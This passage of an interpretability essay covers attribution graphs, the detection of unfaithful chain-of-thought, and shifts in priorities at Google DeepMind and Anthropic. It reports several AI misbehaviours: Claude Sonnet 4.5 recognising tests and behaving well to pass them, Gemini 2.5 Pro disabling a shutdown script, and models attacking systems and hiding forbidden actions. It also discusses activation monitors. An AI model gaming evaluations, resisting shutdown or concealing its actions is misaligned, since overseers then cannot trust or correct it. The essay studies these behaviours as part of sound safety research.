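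Goel and colleagues also asked whether the model withheld the right answer strategically, by reasoning about how to keep it from the user. The traced mechanism contains no step that searches for the wrong answer. It only makes the right one harder to select, which could explain why accuracy fell to about 50% and not close to zero. This is evidence against an elaborate strategy but doesn't rule one out, because part of the computation remains untraced.

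### From selected prompts to general claims

Lindsey and colleagues estimate informally that about a quarter of the prompts they tried yielded satisfying insight, though they say this is hard to quantify. The figure depends on which prompts they chose and what they found satisfying. They describe their published cases as existence proofs drawn from a biased sample, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Existence proofs show that a model can work in a certain way but not how often it does, and the prompts that yielded no insight may involve quite different mechanisms.

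When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, for example, features for possible final words of the second line, such as "rabbit", were active at the line break before it. Changing these features at the line break changed the word that ended the line. But the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the dictionary lacked features for the planned words in the other poems, or the model doesn't always plan. Planning would be a general explanation of how the model rhymes only in the first case.

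Simplified diagrams can also make a process look more orderly than it is. In one medical prompt, features for a pregnant patient's symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and those features promoted asking about further signs of it. Suppressing them changed the suggested question to one about appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. Although these steps resemble a doctor's reasoning, the symptoms contributed very unequally, and pregnancy had by far the largest effect. In another prompt, about a tired patient with swollen ankles, features for acute coronary syndrome received only weak input from any of the symptoms. The researchers could not tell whether the model was comparing diagnoses.

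Recurrence is easier to check when researchers build many graphs for one behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues did this with 200 harmful requests and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when the model refused. This result supports a general claim about refusals better than a single graph would, but it doesn't establish what share of the refusals those features explain.

Long answers are harder to explain, because each graph covers only one output token. In response to one trick prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku spelled out a forbidden word, began to comply and then declined in the next sentence. A graph for the first token could explain why it started to comply, but not why it stopped. Each token also becomes part of the input for the next one, so a full explanation has to connect the graphs.

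Suppose ten tokens determined an answer, and each had an independent one-in-four chance of yielding a satisfying graph. On average, we would understand 2.5 of them, and the chance of understanding all ten would be about one in a million. These chances are probably not independent in practice, but success on single tokens doesn't automatically carry over to long answers.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, try to reduce the work. They study chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, which may not match the computation that produces the answer. For each sentence, they discard the tokens that the model was nearly certain of. They then replace each remaining token, let the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measure how much the sentence's meaning and the model's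 later predictions change. They include only the most influential tokens in the graph.

The method then compares the sequence of graphs with the written reasoning and treats a large mismatch as a sign that the reasoning is unfaithful. It outperformed earlier detectors on four datasets. But a second neural network compresses each graph into a vector before the comparison, so Shen and colleagues can flag suspicious reasoning but cannot say what the model did instead.

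### Google DeepMind's turn to pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team that had tried to explain how Pythia looks up athletes' sports announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it no longer pursues complete reverse-engineering. The team now works on problems that bear directly on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

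The team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own. It lists several obstacles, including superposition across layers, self-repair and persistent dictionary errors. Models also increasingly act over many turns and use outside tools, so the process to be explained is much longer. Models designed to be interpretable are still too expensive to compete with the leading ones.

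The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a safety goal, and tries the simplest methods first. Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers derived a direction for this awareness from one pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's states. The rate then rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this method, and nobody had a full account of the model's computation.

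Some questions could be answered without looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

The best argument for the pragmatic approach is that partial understanding has already solved practical problems, and proxy tasks can expose failures that technical measures miss. The Google DeepMind team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model's states. It learned more by testing whether classifiers built on the autoencoders' features worked better on unfamiliar data, and found that they mostly did not. The team still values these features for discovering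 things researchers did not know to look for, including a model's representations of entities it can and cannot recall facts about.

In the post, the team also holds research on tiny models such as GPT-2 small to a higher standard, because their quirks may not generalise. But it doesn't call for an end to reverse-engineering, which it describes as "one bet among several". Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with the team's leader, Neel Nanda, summarises Nanda's view more bleakly, saying that the most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

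### The case for continued reverse-engineering

Critics dispute the premise that researchers can recognise valuable work in advance or test it within a short time. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, so a demand for a clear route to impact within ten years might have steered them away from their most important work.

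*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to how the pragmatic approach scores methods. Studying a model's internals takes more resources than using only its inputs and outputs, but the approach judges both by the same results. The essay argues that this selects for work that improves the metric rather than work that produces understanding.

Google DeepMind's warning about proxy tasks strengthens this objection. A lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie, could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. More varied tests may reveal the flaw, but only if someone thinks of the right ones. Knowing the mechanism the detector responds to would help researchers predict where it will fail. In the multiple-choice study, for example, a successful steering experiment alone would not have shown that the model usually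 still represented the right answer.

Some researchers also reject the list of obstacles. If neurons are as clean as Cammarata argues, superposition and dictionary errors are much smaller obstacles than the Google DeepMind team believes.

In the post's appendix, the team concedes that undirected research might produce the largest breakthroughs and that some of the field should pursue it, though team members disagree about how much. But the team argues that researchers already favour such work because they enjoy it, so the next person to join the field will probably do more good on a practical problem. It recommends exploring for about two weeks before checking for results, and says researchers can continue if they see progress.

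Commenters also disagree about how much understanding safety requires. Some think that many partial measures can greatly reduce the risk from AI, and they see the examples of Sonnet and Gemini as evidence that this approach works. Others think that only a fundamental science of intelligence could solve the problem. If they are right, success on proxy tasks would not show that the field is getting closer to a solution. The experiments on factual recall can't settle this dispute, because the answer depends on what future models will be like.

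### Anthropic's changed priorities

A year later, on December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now focuses more on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of abstraction.

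Lindsey starts from what safety work now needs. AI models, including Anthropic's, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was representing when it acted and which parts of the context influenced it. These questions concern particular incidents, so a partial explanation can be useful even if it doesn't generalise to all of the model's behaviour.

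The other concern is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey therefore wants to develop monitors that inspect a model's internal activations.

The two groups differ more over how to do research than over its purpose. According to Google DeepMind's post, which includes a comparison that Lindsey helped with, Lindsey's team uses measurable tasks mainly as a final check. Before that, the team follows its curiosity and tries many methods until it understands what is happening. Google DeepMind considers the team unusually successful at this, but doubts that most researchers could safely work without stricter limits.

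The decline of written reasoning also affects the argument for simple methods. Reading Gemini's reasoning was enough to explain why it resisted shutdown, but this would fail on a model that reached its decision without writing the reasons down. Researchers would then have to look inside the model, though a probe or a steering direction might be enough. Whether they also need a traced circuit depends on whether they only want to detect a problem or want to find its cause, which requires ruling out other mechanisms that could have produced the same behaviour.
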